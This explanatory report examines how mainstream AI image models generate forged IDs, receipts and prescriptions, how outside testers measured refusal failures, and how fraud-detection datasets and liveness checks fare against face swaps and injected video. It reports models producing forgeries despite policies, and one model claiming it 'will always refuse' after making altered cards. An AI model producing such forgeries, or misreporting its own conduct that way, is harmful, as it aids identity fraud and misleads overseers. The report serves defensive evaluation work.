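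The reporter noted flaws in the forgeries. The handwriting on the prescriptions looked as if someone had written it on a tablet, a receipt had the right total but the wrong sales tax, and a map on a fake ride receipt showed a car crossing water where there was no bridge. The reporter expected a fake driver's license to fail at airport security but thought it might satisfy a hotel receptionist who accepted a photo of a card. The reporter did not try the license on anyone. Several of the errors were factual, and a clerk who checks only how a document looks would probably miss them.

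OpenAI told The Atlantic that it wanted to give users "as much creative freedom as possible" while enforcing its policies, the same phrase it had used with Axios a year earlier. It also cited its layers of safety filters and the metadata in its images, though it has acknowledged that metadata is easily lost. Google's models also produced fake materials for the reporter, and a company spokesperson said its tools "continually get better" at enforcing their limits. In the replies the article quotes, neither company disputed that its product had made the images.

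The reporter concluded that OpenAI's protections were clearly "not working very well". That is a fair reading for everyday paperwork, even without a count of refusals, because one person made a wide range of fakes in about a week. That would have been difficult if the filters had stopped most such requests.

### A Bangladeshi identity card

Dismislab, a Bangladeshi group that investigates online misinformation, tested how four models respond over a whole conversation. Abrar's *We tested four AI models on fake IDs* describes how the group's researchers gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok the same sample national identity card and the same series of requests to change it into a card for a fictional man. Two models made the changes without any warning. The other two sometimes objected but still altered part of the card.

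The models objected inconsistently. One refused to make certain changes, made some of them anyway while carrying out a later request, and then refused something else. It refused two of the four kinds of change the researchers asked for, but they still got a plausible-looking card. That model would have a 50% refusal rate if scored by request, but a 100% failure rate if scored by finished card. Another model kept warning that forging identity cards was illegal while it continued to edit one, though the result was visibly crude.

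Dismislab then tried sample cards from Malaysia and the US state of Arizona, for Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim and US President Donald Trump. One model that had partly altered the Bangladeshi card refused both outright. Because Dismislab had changed both the country and the fame of the cardholder, the refusals may have been due to the two men's fame rather than to developers protecting some countries' documents better than others. A card for a fictional Arizona resident would have allowed a better comparison.

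Abrar also compared the models' behavior with their developers' published rules. All four companies prohibit fraud, but for two of them he found no public policy stating that their models would always refuse to make a government identity document. When the researchers asked one of the models about this after the test, the response was that it "will always refuse the request", although it had already produced several altered cards.

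Dismislab did not repeat the conversations often enough to calculate rates, and it did not submit the cards to any identity check. Its choice of document is still informative because Bangladeshis use the card to open bank accounts, register SIM cards and apply for jobs, often with little more than a visual inspection. A lawyer at the country's Supreme Court told the group that a fake might not work where someone can verify the card, but that in many everyday situations nobody can. In those situations, a model's refusal may be one of the few obstacles for a novice.

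### Why OpenAI's figures are so much lower

The tests differ in almost every respect that affects a percentage.

| Test | What counted as a failure | Counted out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI or Not | Any recognizable identity document | 75 attempts on 16 models | 92% |
| The Atlantic | Any image the reporter considered fraudulent | Not reported | More than 100 images |
| Abrar | No fixed definition | A series of requests to each of four models | Mixed |
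| OpenAI, Images 2.0 | An image that broke policy and passed the filters | 3,112 prompts on all forbidden subjects | 0.9% |

Both figures can be correct. OpenAI's averages one product's results over many subjects, while AI or Not's averages the results of 16 products on a single subject. OpenAI's grader might also have passed a clumsy identity card that AI or Not counted as a success.

OpenAI's average is a poor guide to how often requests for forged paperwork succeed. At a rate of 0.9%, the Atlantic's reporter would have needed more than 11,000 requests to get 100 forbidden images. Even at the 2.45% OpenAI later measured for the same model in its category for wrongdoing, the reporter would have needed about 4,000, which is still too many to make by hand in a week "with little effort".

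There are two likely explanations, and both may be true. OpenAI's grader may not count many of these images as violations, especially receipts and screenshots with innocent uses. Its test prompts may also be so unlike actual forgery requests that the result doesn't measure how the model handles them. OpenAI could resolve the question by publishing a separate figure for identity documents.

Until it does, the outside tests are the better guide to how models respond to requests for fake documents, because the testers made such requests. A detection company, a magazine and a misinformation research group, which have different motives, all obtained the images from mainstream products. Their results are strong evidence that refusals were not a dependable barrier in those products, but poor evidence for any particular refusal rate. OpenAI has released two newer image models since the Atlantic and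 AI or Not tested Images 2.0, and its safeguards may have improved.

### What a fair refusal test would report

*Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers publish the refusal categories they have tested "with explicit denominators", so that outsiders can tell measured results from promises. (This Wu is not the lead author of *AIForge-Doc*.) The report reviews public sources on AI-made images and includes no tests of its own, but its advice addresses the main weakness of existing tests. For identity documents, developers would report the number of attempts and refusals for each model, document type and access route.

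Useful comparisons would take many more attempts than anyone outside the companies has reported. A tester would need about 200 attempts on each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one that refuses 90% of requests from one that refuses 80%. Testing 16 models would take about 3,200 attempts, more than 40 times as many as AI or Not made.

The tester would also have to define what counts as a failure before starting, and count harmless substitutes, crude fakes and convincing fakes separately. The reviewers should see genuine documents mixed in with the fakes, without knowing which are which. Submitting the convincing fakes to an isolated checking system would then show how the refusal rate relates to the rate at which fakes are accepted, which none of the three outside tests attempted.

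Wu and colleagues point out that someone who edits an image can keep asking for corrections, so the risk depends on the whole exchange rather than on a single request. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success when each one starts afresh. If a filter has a 90% chance of refusing each request, independently of the others, a user has a 65% chance of getting at least one image in ten tries. Testers should therefore report how many users succeed within a fixed number of attempts, and whether the company suspends their accounts before they succeed. Wu and colleagues also ask developers to test their cheap and bulk services as thoroughly as their flagship models, because low prices make repeated attempts affordable.

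Results also go out of date quickly. The Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, has a useful model for this in its work on election disinformation. For *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) reran their spring tests of six image generators in October 2026 and found real safety improvements at only one company. Repeating the same requests lets testers compare results between rounds, though they should also add new requests in each round. Testers can publish full counts without publishing the requests. AI or Not kept its prompts out of its public report and offered the details to vendors, journalists and qualified researchers under embargo.

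A fair test would also include requests from honest users. Wu and colleagues want safeguards that keep clearly framed creative and educational uses practical. A tester could check this by asking for a brighter copy of a dark photo of the user's own license, or for a film-prop ID from an invented country, and reporting how often the model refuses.

Some honest requests, such as those from a bank's fraud-prevention team, are harder to score because they can look identical to a criminal's. Whether a model should fulfill them depends on who is asking, so testers should report the results for these requests separately. For high-risk uses of developer interfaces, the report recommends vetting customers, which would let a company serve the fraud team without serving everyone who claims to belong to one.

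## Test forgeries made for fraud prevention

Companies that check identity documents need forgeries to train their detection software and others to test it, and both sets have to keep up with what criminals currently submit. Microblink, which sells identity checks, trained its detector for AI-made documents on large collections of genuine and AI-generated IDs. Without test forgeries, a service can count the honest customers it turns away, but it can't measure its APCER, the share of forgeries it accepts as genuine.

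Suitable documents are hard to get. Boned, Talarmain and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic dataset of ID and Travel Documents*, explain that nobody can publish a dataset of real documents because they contain personal information, and that forged ones are scarce and vary between fraudsters. According to Das and colleagues, university researchers can often make plenty of fakes but can't get genuine documents because of privacy laws. Help Net Security's *Research shows identity document checks are missing key signals* reports that more than 60% of the studies in a review of work from 2020 to 2025 used private data, which makes it hard for other researchers to compare results.

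Recruiting volunteers is possible but expensive. The US General Services Administration enlisted 3,991 people to photograph their documents and faces for a study of whether commercial checks treat demographic groups fairly. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *IDSPACE* that the cost grows with the number of groups and document types a study covers. Volunteers also supply only genuine documents, so researchers have to get forgeries from another source.

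Copying official documents also creates legal trouble. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2024) write in *IDNet* that producing synthetic datasets that accurately mimic real documents "amounts to counterfeit documents". Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes realistic enough to be useful without being dangerous.

### Invented cards

*FantasyID* (Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) uses invented cards to avoid copying any legal document. The researchers made 13 designs in ten languages, with fictional personal details, photographs of real people from open collections, and patterned backgrounds like those on official cards. They printed 362 cards on plastic and captured each one with two phones and an office scanner, which gave 1,086 genuine images. They then changed the face, the text or both in copies of these images to represent injection attacks, using specialized editing models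 instead of general-purpose ones such as ChatGPT.

Inventing the cards also avoided a problem in several earlier datasets, which used official specimens with the word "specimen" digitally removed. The edit left traces in images labeled as genuine, which could mislead a detector that looks for signs of editing.

Korshunov and colleagues tested four published detectors without retraining them. They set each detector's threshold to let through 10% of the forgeries in one part of the dataset, then applied that threshold to another part. Their abstract reports "false negative rates close to 50%". The paper counts genuine cards as positives, so this means the detectors rejected about half of the genuine cards, not that they missed half of the forgeries.

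| Detector | Genuine cards rejected (BPCER) | All forgeries accepted (APCER) | Face-only forgeries accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMFusion | 47.7% | 4.0% | 28.0% |
| TruFor | 62.0% | 4.9% | 34.7% |
| FatFormer | 92.3% | 6.5% | 24.0% |
| UniFD | 92.7% | 8.3% | 7.3% |

The detectors stopped more than 90% of the forgeries, but only by rejecting between half and nearly all of the genuine cards. FatFormer and UniFD rejected almost everything, real or fake, and did about as well as guessing.

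The low overall APCER of the two better detectors, MMFusion and TruFor, also depends on the mix of forgeries. About 86% of the test forgeries had altered text and an authentic face, and both detectors accepted at most 0.1% of those. If half the forgeries had been face swaps, MMFusion would have accepted about 14% of all forgeries.

Much of the trouble with altered text came from the threshold, which suited the first set of cards but was far too strict for the second. MMFusion's AUC for these edits was above 0.99, so a different threshold would have caught nearly all of them while rejecting few genuine cards. Banks face the same difficulty because they must choose a threshold before they know what forgers will send. For face swaps, MMFusion's AUC was only 0.62, so no threshold would have worked well.

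### Real documents on a closed server

The DeepID Challenge, a contest at the ICCV 2025 computer-vision conference, tested whether programs that detect forgeries on invented cards can also detect them on real documents. As Korshunov, Vidit and colleagues describe in *DeepID Challenge of Detecting Synthetic Manipulations in ID Documents*, the entrants received FantasyID cards to train on. The organizers then scored them on other FantasyID cards and on 20,000 images of real documents, some of them altered, from the company PXL Vision. The entrants never saw the real documents; they submitted their programs, which the organizers ran on an offline server.

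Twenty-six teams took part, and six beat the baseline, TruFor. The organizers scored teams with the F1 measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed forgeries and false alarms. Real documents counted for 70% of the total.

| Team | F1 on invented cards | F1 on real documents | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | 0.991 | 0.719 | 0.801 |
| Incode | 0.868 | 0.753 | 0.788 |
| AG | 0.958 | 0.711 | 0.785 |
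| UAM-Biometrics | 0.712 | 0.788 | 0.765 |
| Hardik | 0.839 | 0.658 | 0.712 |
| Reagvis | 0.816 | 0.663 | 0.709 |
| TruFor (baseline) | 0.807 | 0.662 | 0.706 |

Sunlight, the winner, was nearly perfect on invented cards but only modestly better than the baseline on real documents. UAM-Biometrics did worst of all on the invented cards and best on the real ones. (The organizers write that every method scored lower on real documents, but their own figures show that this team scored higher.)

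The six teams' rankings on invented cards and on real documents are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of about −0.09. Six teams is a very small sample, and selecting them by combined score can hide a relationship that exists among all 26. Still, a bank choosing a detector by FantasyID score alone would have picked Sunlight's, although UAM-Biometrics and Incode both did better on real documents.

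The invented cards were more useful for training. UAM-Biometrics retrained the TruFor detector on FantasyID with a method meant to preserve what it had already learned. The retrained detector scored 0.788 on real documents, compared with 0.662 for the original. It also beat Incode, a company that had trained its own models on about 100,000 images of ID documents.

These scores are not acceptance rates. The organizers applied the same fixed threshold to every entry, so some low scores may reflect a poorly suited threshold more than an inability to tell real from fake. Sunlight also noticed that the genuine and forged FantasyID images differed in compression quality, an accidental clue that could help a detector score well. Sunlight varied the compression during training, which should have reduced this effect.

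The hardest forgeries to detect were real documents in which the organizers had changed a single field, such as the date of birth, with a model they had adapted for the purpose. No team detected them better than chance. This is a warning about skilled attackers, but it doesn't show what a novice could achieve with a chatbot.

### Synthetic versions of real document types

The documents in IDNet and IDSpace resemble official ones more closely than those in FantasyID do. Guan and colleagues built IDNet with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security to help researchers train and compare fraud detectors. It has 837,060 images of 20 document types from ten US states and ten European countries. One image in seven shows an unaltered document, and the rest contain simulated fraud.

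The variety matters because detectors transfer badly between document types. Guan and colleagues trained a detector to recognize face morphs, which are portraits that blend two people's faces. Its accuracy was 98.65% on West Virginia driver's licenses but 50.55% on Arizona licenses, about the same as guessing. A company that tests its software on one state's license therefore learns little about how well it works on another's.

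IDSpace, from some of the same researchers, generates synthetic documents for testing commercial products. Xie and colleagues write that US agencies lack the data to evaluate vendors' software. They want a detector to give the same results on the synthetic documents as on the originals, and report 15–45% better consistency than with earlier methods. But the originals came from MIDV-2020, a public collection that Das and colleagues describe as laminated paper mock-ups without real security features. It has not been tested whether the results would also match for documents in circulation.

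Both projects use AI-generated portraits, and Guan and colleagues say they did not aim to replicate real documents exactly. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that criminals might misuse their work, and say they left out working elements such as scannable barcodes to limit its realism. These measures protect real people's privacy well but are weaker protection against misuse, because a service that never reads the barcode won't detect that it doesn't work.

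Anyone can download either dataset. Xie and colleagues count more than 11,000 downloads of parts of IDNet. Because the dataset comes in eight parts, that could be as few as 1,400 complete copies, but it still indicates considerable demand. With that many copies downloaded, nobody could recall the dataset if it turned out to help forgers.

### What safer documents fail to test

Making test documents safer usually removes something that a detector needs. When Guan and colleagues blacked out the personal details on IDNet documents, detection accuracy fell to 50%, because the simulated frauds were in the covered fields.

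For *Privacy-Aware Detection of Fake Identity Documents* (2025), Muñoz-Haro, Tolosana and colleagues released more than 900,000 small patches from 2,000 images of real and fake IDs, so that no one has to share a whole document. The patches preserve the texture of real cards but, as Das and colleagues note, lose the overall layout and any contradictions between fields, such as an expiry date earlier than the issue date.

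A dataset can also be too easy. Entrust's *Detecting fraud in the age of AI* (2025) reports a false acceptance rate of 0.0% across 835,834 IDNet documents. Only 717,480 of the dataset's images contain a simulated fraud, so Entrust's total must include at least 118,000 that IDNet labels as unaltered. Entrust did not report how many of those its software rejected. If the software recognized every IDNet image as artificial, it could have scored 0.0% without detecting any alterations.

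Entrust calls IDNet "far less representative" of what its customers face than its own tests, for which it has reproduced more than 100 kinds of document attack. That may well be true, but the most realistic tests are often the hardest to verify, and outsiders can't check Entrust's because its collection is private.

### One request from two kinds of user

General-purpose models could quickly supply test forgeries, including examples of what criminals get from the same models. But a fraud team's request may be identical to a forger's, and anyone can claim to work for a bank. The stated purpose of a request affected results in AI or Not's audit, so such claims apparently change how some models respond.

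A simple formula shows how much weight they deserve:

*odds that the user is honest = previous odds × (share of honest users who give this reason ÷ share of forgers who give it)*

Any reason that reliably persuades a model to help will become weaker evidence of honesty as more forgers learn to give it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that forgers outnumber fraud teams four to one among people who ask for a realistic driver's license. If 80% of the teams but only 20% of the forgers say they are testing a detector, the people who say so are evenly split between the two groups. Once every forger says it, forgers outnumber teams five to one among those who give this reason, which is slightly worse than the original four to one.

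Refusals do not appear to have been the main obstacle for the dataset builders. The FantasyID team adapted and ran its own editing models, so it did not have to get past a chatbot's filters. Xie and colleagues got images of ID cards from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-Image-1 but rejected them as test material because the models changed the layout or background and got the lettering wrong. AI or Not, which also works on fraud prevention, obtained documents in 92% of its attempts.

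But academic teams and detection companies may be better placed than most to make test forgeries. A small bank without its own AI specialists has fewer ways to make them, and its lawyers may forbid it to work around a filter that a forger would evade.

### Options for developers and researchers

The simplest policy is to refuse every request for a realistic identity document, and lying about the purpose would not get around it. This would also block fraud-prevention teams and film crews, while forgers could still buy templates or run a downloadable model. It would hurt defenders most if detectors need examples from each new image model, as they seem to need examples of each document type.

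Allowing only fictional or marked documents would satisfy many honest users. A license from an invented country works as a film prop, and a bank that checks for known document types should reject it. The UAM-Biometrics results suggest that such cards can also help train detectors, but the DeepID rankings show that they are less suitable for a final test. A detector may also learn to recognize a visible mark such as "specimen" instead of the forgery, and erasing the mark leaves its own traces.

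A developer could instead make exceptions for customers whose identity and business it has verified, as *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* recommends for high-risk uses. In the example above, if 90% of fraud teams and 1% of forgers passed the vetting, the odds of an approved user being honest would be more than 22 to 1. The developer could also log requests and hold the customer to a contract. But vetting costs money and could exclude independent researchers and small firms, and forgers can still get hold of an approved account. The quality of the vetting also matters. Microblink asks for a company email address before people can try its detector, which shows where someone has an account but not what they intend to do.

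For datasets, the DeepID server shows that researchers can test on real documents without distributing them. Das and colleagues recommend controlled-access facilities of this kind, with standard audit logs and clear limits on redistribution. However, entrants can't examine the documents their software got wrong, and everyone must trust the host's labels and scores. A company that supplies the documents may also have a commercial interest in the outcome.

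Das and colleagues would also withhold sensitive prompts, working forgery instructions and reusable high-resolution templates. Restricting access makes the most sense for such templates and for real documents, because a leak could do lasting harm, and much less sense for invented cards like FantasyID's, which are valuable mostly because they are open to everyone.

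## Face swaps and injected video in liveness checks

A forged document alone is not enough to pass a remote identity check. To pass the face match and the liveness check, a criminal using a stranger's identity also has to appear on camera with the stranger's face. Face-swap software made this possible before general-purpose video models were good enough to try, so it is the baseline for judging what those models add.

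### The World Economic Forum's review of 25 tools

The main public review of this software is the World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (January 2026). It comes from the Cybercrime Atlas, a research group that the Forum hosts. The bank Santander and the security company Group-IB led the work. The researchers collected tools that people had discussed on darknet forums, Telegram channels and other social media between July 2024 and April 2025. They assessed 17 face-swapping tools and eight tools for injection attacks, which replace the camera's signal with false video, but withheld the tools' names.

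They rated the face-swapping tools on 16 criteria, including whether a tool worked live, how well it followed the user's expressions and whether it adapted to changes in lighting. They rated the injection tools on a separate list of 15 criteria, including delay, picture quality and resistance to detection.

| Characteristic | Tools out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Swaps faces live | 5 |
| Swaps faces live and can pass the result to a live check | 3 |
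| Preserves fine facial expressions | 6 |
| Has improved blending or handling of poor light | 2 |
| Clones voices | 0 |
| Made mainly for entertainment or creative use | about 11 |

The researchers considered the risk greatest for tools that could swap faces live, feed the result into a check, and reproduce both expressions and lighting well. They did not report how many of the three tools in the second row met the other conditions.

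The review's main weakness is that the researchers did not try the face-swapping tools on any identity check. They state that these findings rest "solely on claims made in the tools' publicly available documentation and websites". They had set out to discover whether the tools could defeat KYC as advertised, which a seller's own description can't settle. One of the 16 criteria was whether a tool could fool a liveness check, an ability that sellers of criminal tools have reason to exaggerate and makers of entertainment software have no reason to mention.

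The researchers are less clear about what they did with the eight injection tools. They refer to "high-level observations and aggregated testing" and say they did not validate the tools against every commercial product, which implies that they tried some products. They don't report the number of attempts, checks or successes. Three of the tools were free and the others cost from about $10 to $3,000. Most had trouble staying in sync with a service's prompts, and the researchers concluded that most seemed unable to defeat modern checks reliably.

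Other parts of the report are more alarming than this evidence justifies. The executive summary describes some tools as already "capable of undermining digital KYC", and the conclusion says the evaluation "has shown" that even moderately good face swaps can deceive certain systems when combined with injection. A subheading in Infosecurity Magazine's *World Economic Forum*, a news article about the report, went further: "Current Commercial Face-Swapping Tools Bypass KYC Protections". As with Musielak's passport, an assessment of what software might do was presented as something it had done.

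The researchers also made five forecasts for the following 12 to 15 months, a period that ends in early 2027:

- AI tools will become easier to get, and attacks more complex.
- Finance and cryptocurrency will remain the main targets, while attacks spread to other industries that check identity.
- Face swaps will become more realistic.
- Presentation attacks will continue, but injection attacks will increase as more services adopt active liveness checks.
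- Differences between countries' rules will hold back defenses at first, though the rules will probably converge later.

These forecasts are plausible but hard to score, because they predict the direction of change but not its size. Any improvement in realism, however small, would fulfill the third. The forecast about injection relies partly on vendors' counts of attempted attacks. The researchers list several developments that could prove the forecasts wrong, including stricter safeguards on mainstream AI models and effective watermarks.

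### Face-swap software and general-purpose video models

The Forum's researchers left a comparison of generative AI models to future work, so their review provides no evidence about general-purpose video models such as OpenAI's Sora or Google's Veo. These models normally produce a finished clip from a written request or a picture, and the clip can't respond to an instruction that the service chooses later. Live face-swap software instead changes the appearance of a person in front of a camera, who can turn their head when asked.

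Purpose-built software has had some success against a working product. On July 23, 2026, Google introduced a way to recover an account with a selfie video. Users first record a reference video while following prompts to move their head. Khambholia's *Red-teaming Google's new selfie video sign-in proves liveness is not enough* describes how a team at Reality Defender tried twice to register a swapped face on an account the company owned, and Google's system accepted it both times.

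Two successes in two attempts do not rule out a true acceptance rate as low as about 16%. The task was also easier than impersonating a bank customer, because a new user's reference video has no earlier face to match. Khambholia acknowledges that the feature is not a KYC check and that the team did not demonstrate taking over another person's account. Reality Defender sells deepfake detection, so it benefits from the conclusion in the title of its write-up.

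There appears to be no published test of Sora or Veo against a bank's liveness check. The nearest evidence is in *KYC* (Tellier and Desmonts, 2026), which reports that a video made with other general-purpose models passed a website's age check. It also reports that human operators noticed flaws in such videos during French certification audits. An age check may only estimate whether someone looks old enough, without comparing the face with a document, and one success on one website can't show how often banks would accept such videos.

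*ExposeAnyone* (2026) reports that earlier detectors of forged faces failed to generalize to videos from Sora 2. The paper's method achieved an average AUC of 0.944, but the comparison covers just three people. The method is also personalized to each person, so it suits a celebrity with hours of public footage better than a new bank customer. These detectors look for signs of forgery in a video, while a liveness check may also prompt the user and inspect the device. A detector's failure on Sora 2 is some reason for concern, but it doesn't mean that a liveness check would fail too.

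When OpenAI launched the Sora app in September 2025, the app scanned users' faces and checked for liveness before letting them appear in videos, according to Ostrovsky (2025) in Time. This check and the launch restrictions on uploading pictures of realistic people would have made Sora awkward to use for impersonating a particular stranger. Other video models may have weaker restrictions or none.

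A general-purpose model helps someone who already has face-swap software only if its videos pass more often or cost less. Sensity, a company that detects deepfakes, reported injecting swapped faces into commercial identity checks in 2022, before Sora and Veo existed. Sensity's chief executive complained in Biometric Update's *Sensity alleges biometric onboarding providers downplaying deepfake threat* that the vendors had played down the results.

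### Why a more realistic face is only part of an attack

An injection attack exploits the channel between the camera and the checking software. If someone injected an old but genuine recording of the account's owner, software that looks for traces of AI would find none. To catch the fraud, the service would have to detect that the video hadn't come from a live camera or that the person wasn't following its instructions, and a better video model doesn't change either requirement.

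NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements*, which contains the US guideline's detailed rules, also treats the channel and the liveness test as separate obstacles. In an invented example, a service detects 90% of injected streams, and 60% of the faces in the rest pass both the liveness test and the face match, so 6% of attacks succeed. A better model that raised the 60% to 90% would increase this to 9%. But if the service detected 99% of injected streams, only 0.9% of attacks would succeed, even with the better model.

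Where a service doesn't check the channel at all, the result depends entirely on the quality of the face, so a better model could matter a great deal.

Tests on working systems suggest that realism often does not decide whether a false video passes. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) tested several kinds of false video on age checks for adult websites. Deepfakes got past eight of ten providers, the same number as ordinary videos, and simple face filters got past nine. Realistic video-game avatars got past four, the fewest of any method. A difference of one provider means little, but deepfakes clearly had no great advantage over much simpler methods. These were age checks, some of them very weak, so the success rates do not carry over to banks.

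Biometric Update's *Academic deepfake research paper suggests liveness detection vulnerable* reports that, in a 2022 academic test of commercial liveness services, some services detected high-quality synthetic video better than lower-quality video. The study found that many services were set up to recognize older techniques or depended too heavily on a particular design. A fake may therefore pass because it is unfamiliar to the software, regardless of how convincing it looks to a person.

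Khambholia distinguishes whether a person is responding in real time from whether the picture shows that person's actual face, which are easy to confuse in a liveness check. In the Google test, a live person appeared with a false face. Prompts are good at exposing prepared clips but are weaker against live face swaps, because the operator can follow them.

Asking users to move can still help if the movement disturbs the face swap. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) tested this in 108 live sessions, some with genuine users and some with real-time face swaps. Adding random gestures to a passive check improved detection overall, but the benefit varied with the gesture and the attack. According to the paper, designers often choose gestures by intuition. The overall improvement is more reliable than any comparison between gestures, because the 108 sessions were divided among several of them.

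### US government tests of the defenses

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has published the most useful independent figures on commercial checks. Its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR) tested document checks, face matching and liveness checks separately. For each measure, DHS set a minimum standard and a stricter goal. The table combines liveness results from Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* with document results that Biometric Update reported separately.

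| Kind of check | Systems tested | Met the minimum standard for fakes accepted | Met the minimum standard for genuine submissions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document check | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Active liveness | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Passive liveness | 12 | 1 | 8 |

Most of the passive systems rejected few genuine users, but only one stopped enough attacks. It accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. The most secure active system accepted no attacks but rejected about 6% of genuine users, just over the 5% limit. Another active system accepted 3.3% of attacks, rejected 4.8% of genuine users, and took 23 seconds on average.

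Active systems met the security standard more often than passive ones, but with only six active and 12 passive systems tested, the difference could be due to chance. The document checks did worst overall, with only one of the seven meeting both standards. The test used genuine documents from only two states, Maryland and California.

Face matching was the strongest part of the RIVR test results. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that 10 of 16 systems met every minimum standard and five met all the goals. According to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*, the median system confused people of similar demographics about 11 times as often as people paired at random. Accurate matching offers little protection against a good face swap, because the attacker presents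 the face that the software is meant to match. The liveness check and the inspection of the video channel have to stop the attack.

The liveness results cover only presentation attacks, so they don't show how often the same products would accept injected video. The published account also doesn't report whether any of the fakes were made with AI.

How well a liveness check works also depends on where people use it. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026), written with a DHS official, tested nine commercial passive systems on selfies from 634 paid volunteers. The vendors had set their systems to reject about 1% of genuine users. The researchers took pictures with three phone models under three conditions and counted how many systems kept this rate below 3% on every phone.

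| Condition | Systems below 3% on every phone | Predicted error for a typical system |
|---|---|---|
| Office lighting, with staff guidance | 7 of 9 | 1.4% |
| Automatic capture by an app, without staff | 4 of 9 | 2.8% |
| Very dim light, with staff guidance | 1 of 9 | 5.4% |

Some products did much worse than average. One system rejected no genuine users in office lighting, but in dim light it rejected 66% of them on one phone and 4% on another. Howard and colleagues included no attacks, so their study measures only inconvenience to genuine users. The results still matter for security, because a bank that sees two-thirds of a group of customers fail will be tempted to make the check less strict.

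### What laboratory certification covers

Vendors often advertise that a laboratory has tested their liveness check against ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing presentation attack detection. The laboratory's staff show the system fakes, such as photographs or masks, and count how many it accepts. The FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2024) sets out similar procedures for the alliance's own certification, including rules on the number of test subjects, their age, gender and skin tone, and the types of fake to use.

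This kind of test covers a deepfake played on a screen in front of the camera, but not the same deepfake fed directly into the software, because that video never passes through the camera. Even an accurate certificate can therefore give a bank no information about injection.

FaceTec, which sells liveness checks, makes this criticism strongly. Biometric Update's *Outdated biometric liveness tests create false sense of security, FaceTec argues* reports the company's view that rapid change made the 2017 standard obsolete within a few years. NIST now refers to a 2023 edition, but that edition still deals with presentation attacks. FaceTec has passed such tests itself and promotes its own alternative, a program that pays people who defeat its product. In its *Liveness Security Report*, FaceTec counts more than 110,000 attacks through the program, compared with about 3,300 in two levels of laboratory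 testing.

The larger number is less impressive than it looks, because thousands of attempts with similar fakes reveal little about a new type of attack, and people who take part in a bounty program may not have a professional criminal's tools. A European laboratory's 14-day test of video injection, which FaceTec also passed, is more relevant to this threat.

### What standards and regulators ask for

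CEN/TS 18099, a technical specification from the European standards body CEN, addresses the gap with guidance on defending against injected biometric data and on planning tests of those defenses. *How Deepfakes Bypass Liveness Checks in Real Identity Verification Systems*, a blog post from the deepfake detection vendor DuckDuckGoose, explains that separate tests are necessary because a liveness check can approve completely synthetic video if the attack takes place before the point where detection operates.

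Financial regulators in Asia have given more general advice. On September 18, 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore published an information paper on deepfakes that describes the risks and measures firms could adopt, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes information paper on Cyber Risks Associated with Deepfakes* (2025). Linklaters' *Singapore MAS sounds the alarm on deepfake dangers for FIs* lists some of these measures, including checking identity documents thoroughly for tampering and using liveness detection that covers deepfakes. Firms have to work out for themselves how the advice applies to their business. On September 29, Singapore's Ministry of Law alerted the dealers it regulates to the paper in *Cyber Risks Associated with Generative Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* (2025).

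The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) was firmer. HKMA's *E-Banking Security ABCD* (2025), a letter to banks, extended its guidance on online banking security to deepfakes "with immediate effect". The "D" in the title stands for deepfake detection.

NIST's *SP 800-63 Digital Identity Guidelines*, written mainly for services that deal with US federal agencies, is the most specific guideline. It lists controls for injection attacks and forged media among the changes from the previous version. Under the chapter on identity proofing, providers must check that a genuine camera produced the video and analyze everything applicants submit for signs of forgery. They should also look for traces of known AI tools and have staff review some of the software's decisions. Employees who conduct the check by live video must make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to move.

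NIST limits the share of presentation attacks and forged documents that a service may accept, but it sets no such limit for injected video. Instead, providers must test their software on forged and genuine media and record which kinds of attack they tried and how many the software missed. Anyone comparing a general-purpose video model with older face-swap software would need these figures. NIST requires providers to publish their biometric test results, but they have to share the miss rates for forged media only with organizations that use their service and ask for them.

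## Reported criminal use and tests of agents

Criminals have used general-purpose models to make false identity evidence. In the best-documented cases, they made it to convince a person, and there is no sign that they submitted it to an automated check. The published cases are therefore better evidence of how criminals use these models than of whether remote identity checks still work. They also suggest that an agent, a model that carries out several steps with tools, might save criminals some of the work of running a fraud, which tests of single images don't measure.

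### The South Korean military ID

In July 2025, someone posing as a South Korean defense institution emailed a request to review a draft ID card for military employees, according to *AI-Driven Deepfake-Based Military ID Forgery APT Campaign* (2025), a report by the South Korean cybersecurity firm Genians. The sender's address closely resembled the institution's real one, and the downloadable file carried the recipient's name. Opening the file started a chain of malware that could steal data and give the attackers remote control of the computer.

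The malware came with a picture of an ID card. Genians traced the picture to ChatGPT through the file's metadata, and a deepfake detector rated it 98% likely to be fake. The metadata is the better evidence because it identifies a particular service, and the hackers had little reason to plant a false trace of ChatGPT. The detector assessed only whether the image was a deepfake, and the report gives no error rate for it. The Korea Times' *N. Korea-backed hacking group uses AI deepfake to target S. Korean institutions* (2025) was more cautious, describing the image as "presumed" to come from a generative model.

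The evidence about who sent the email is less direct. Genians matched the code and servers to earlier attacks and attributed the campaign to a "state-sponsored threat group". Another English version of its findings, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, names the group as Kimsuky. *North Korean hackers used ChatGPT to help forge deepfake ID* (Lee, 2025), a Bloomberg story, also names Kimsuky and describes it as a cyber-espionage unit suspected of working for North Korea. In their survey, Das and colleagues say only that the group "reportedly" forged the IDs.

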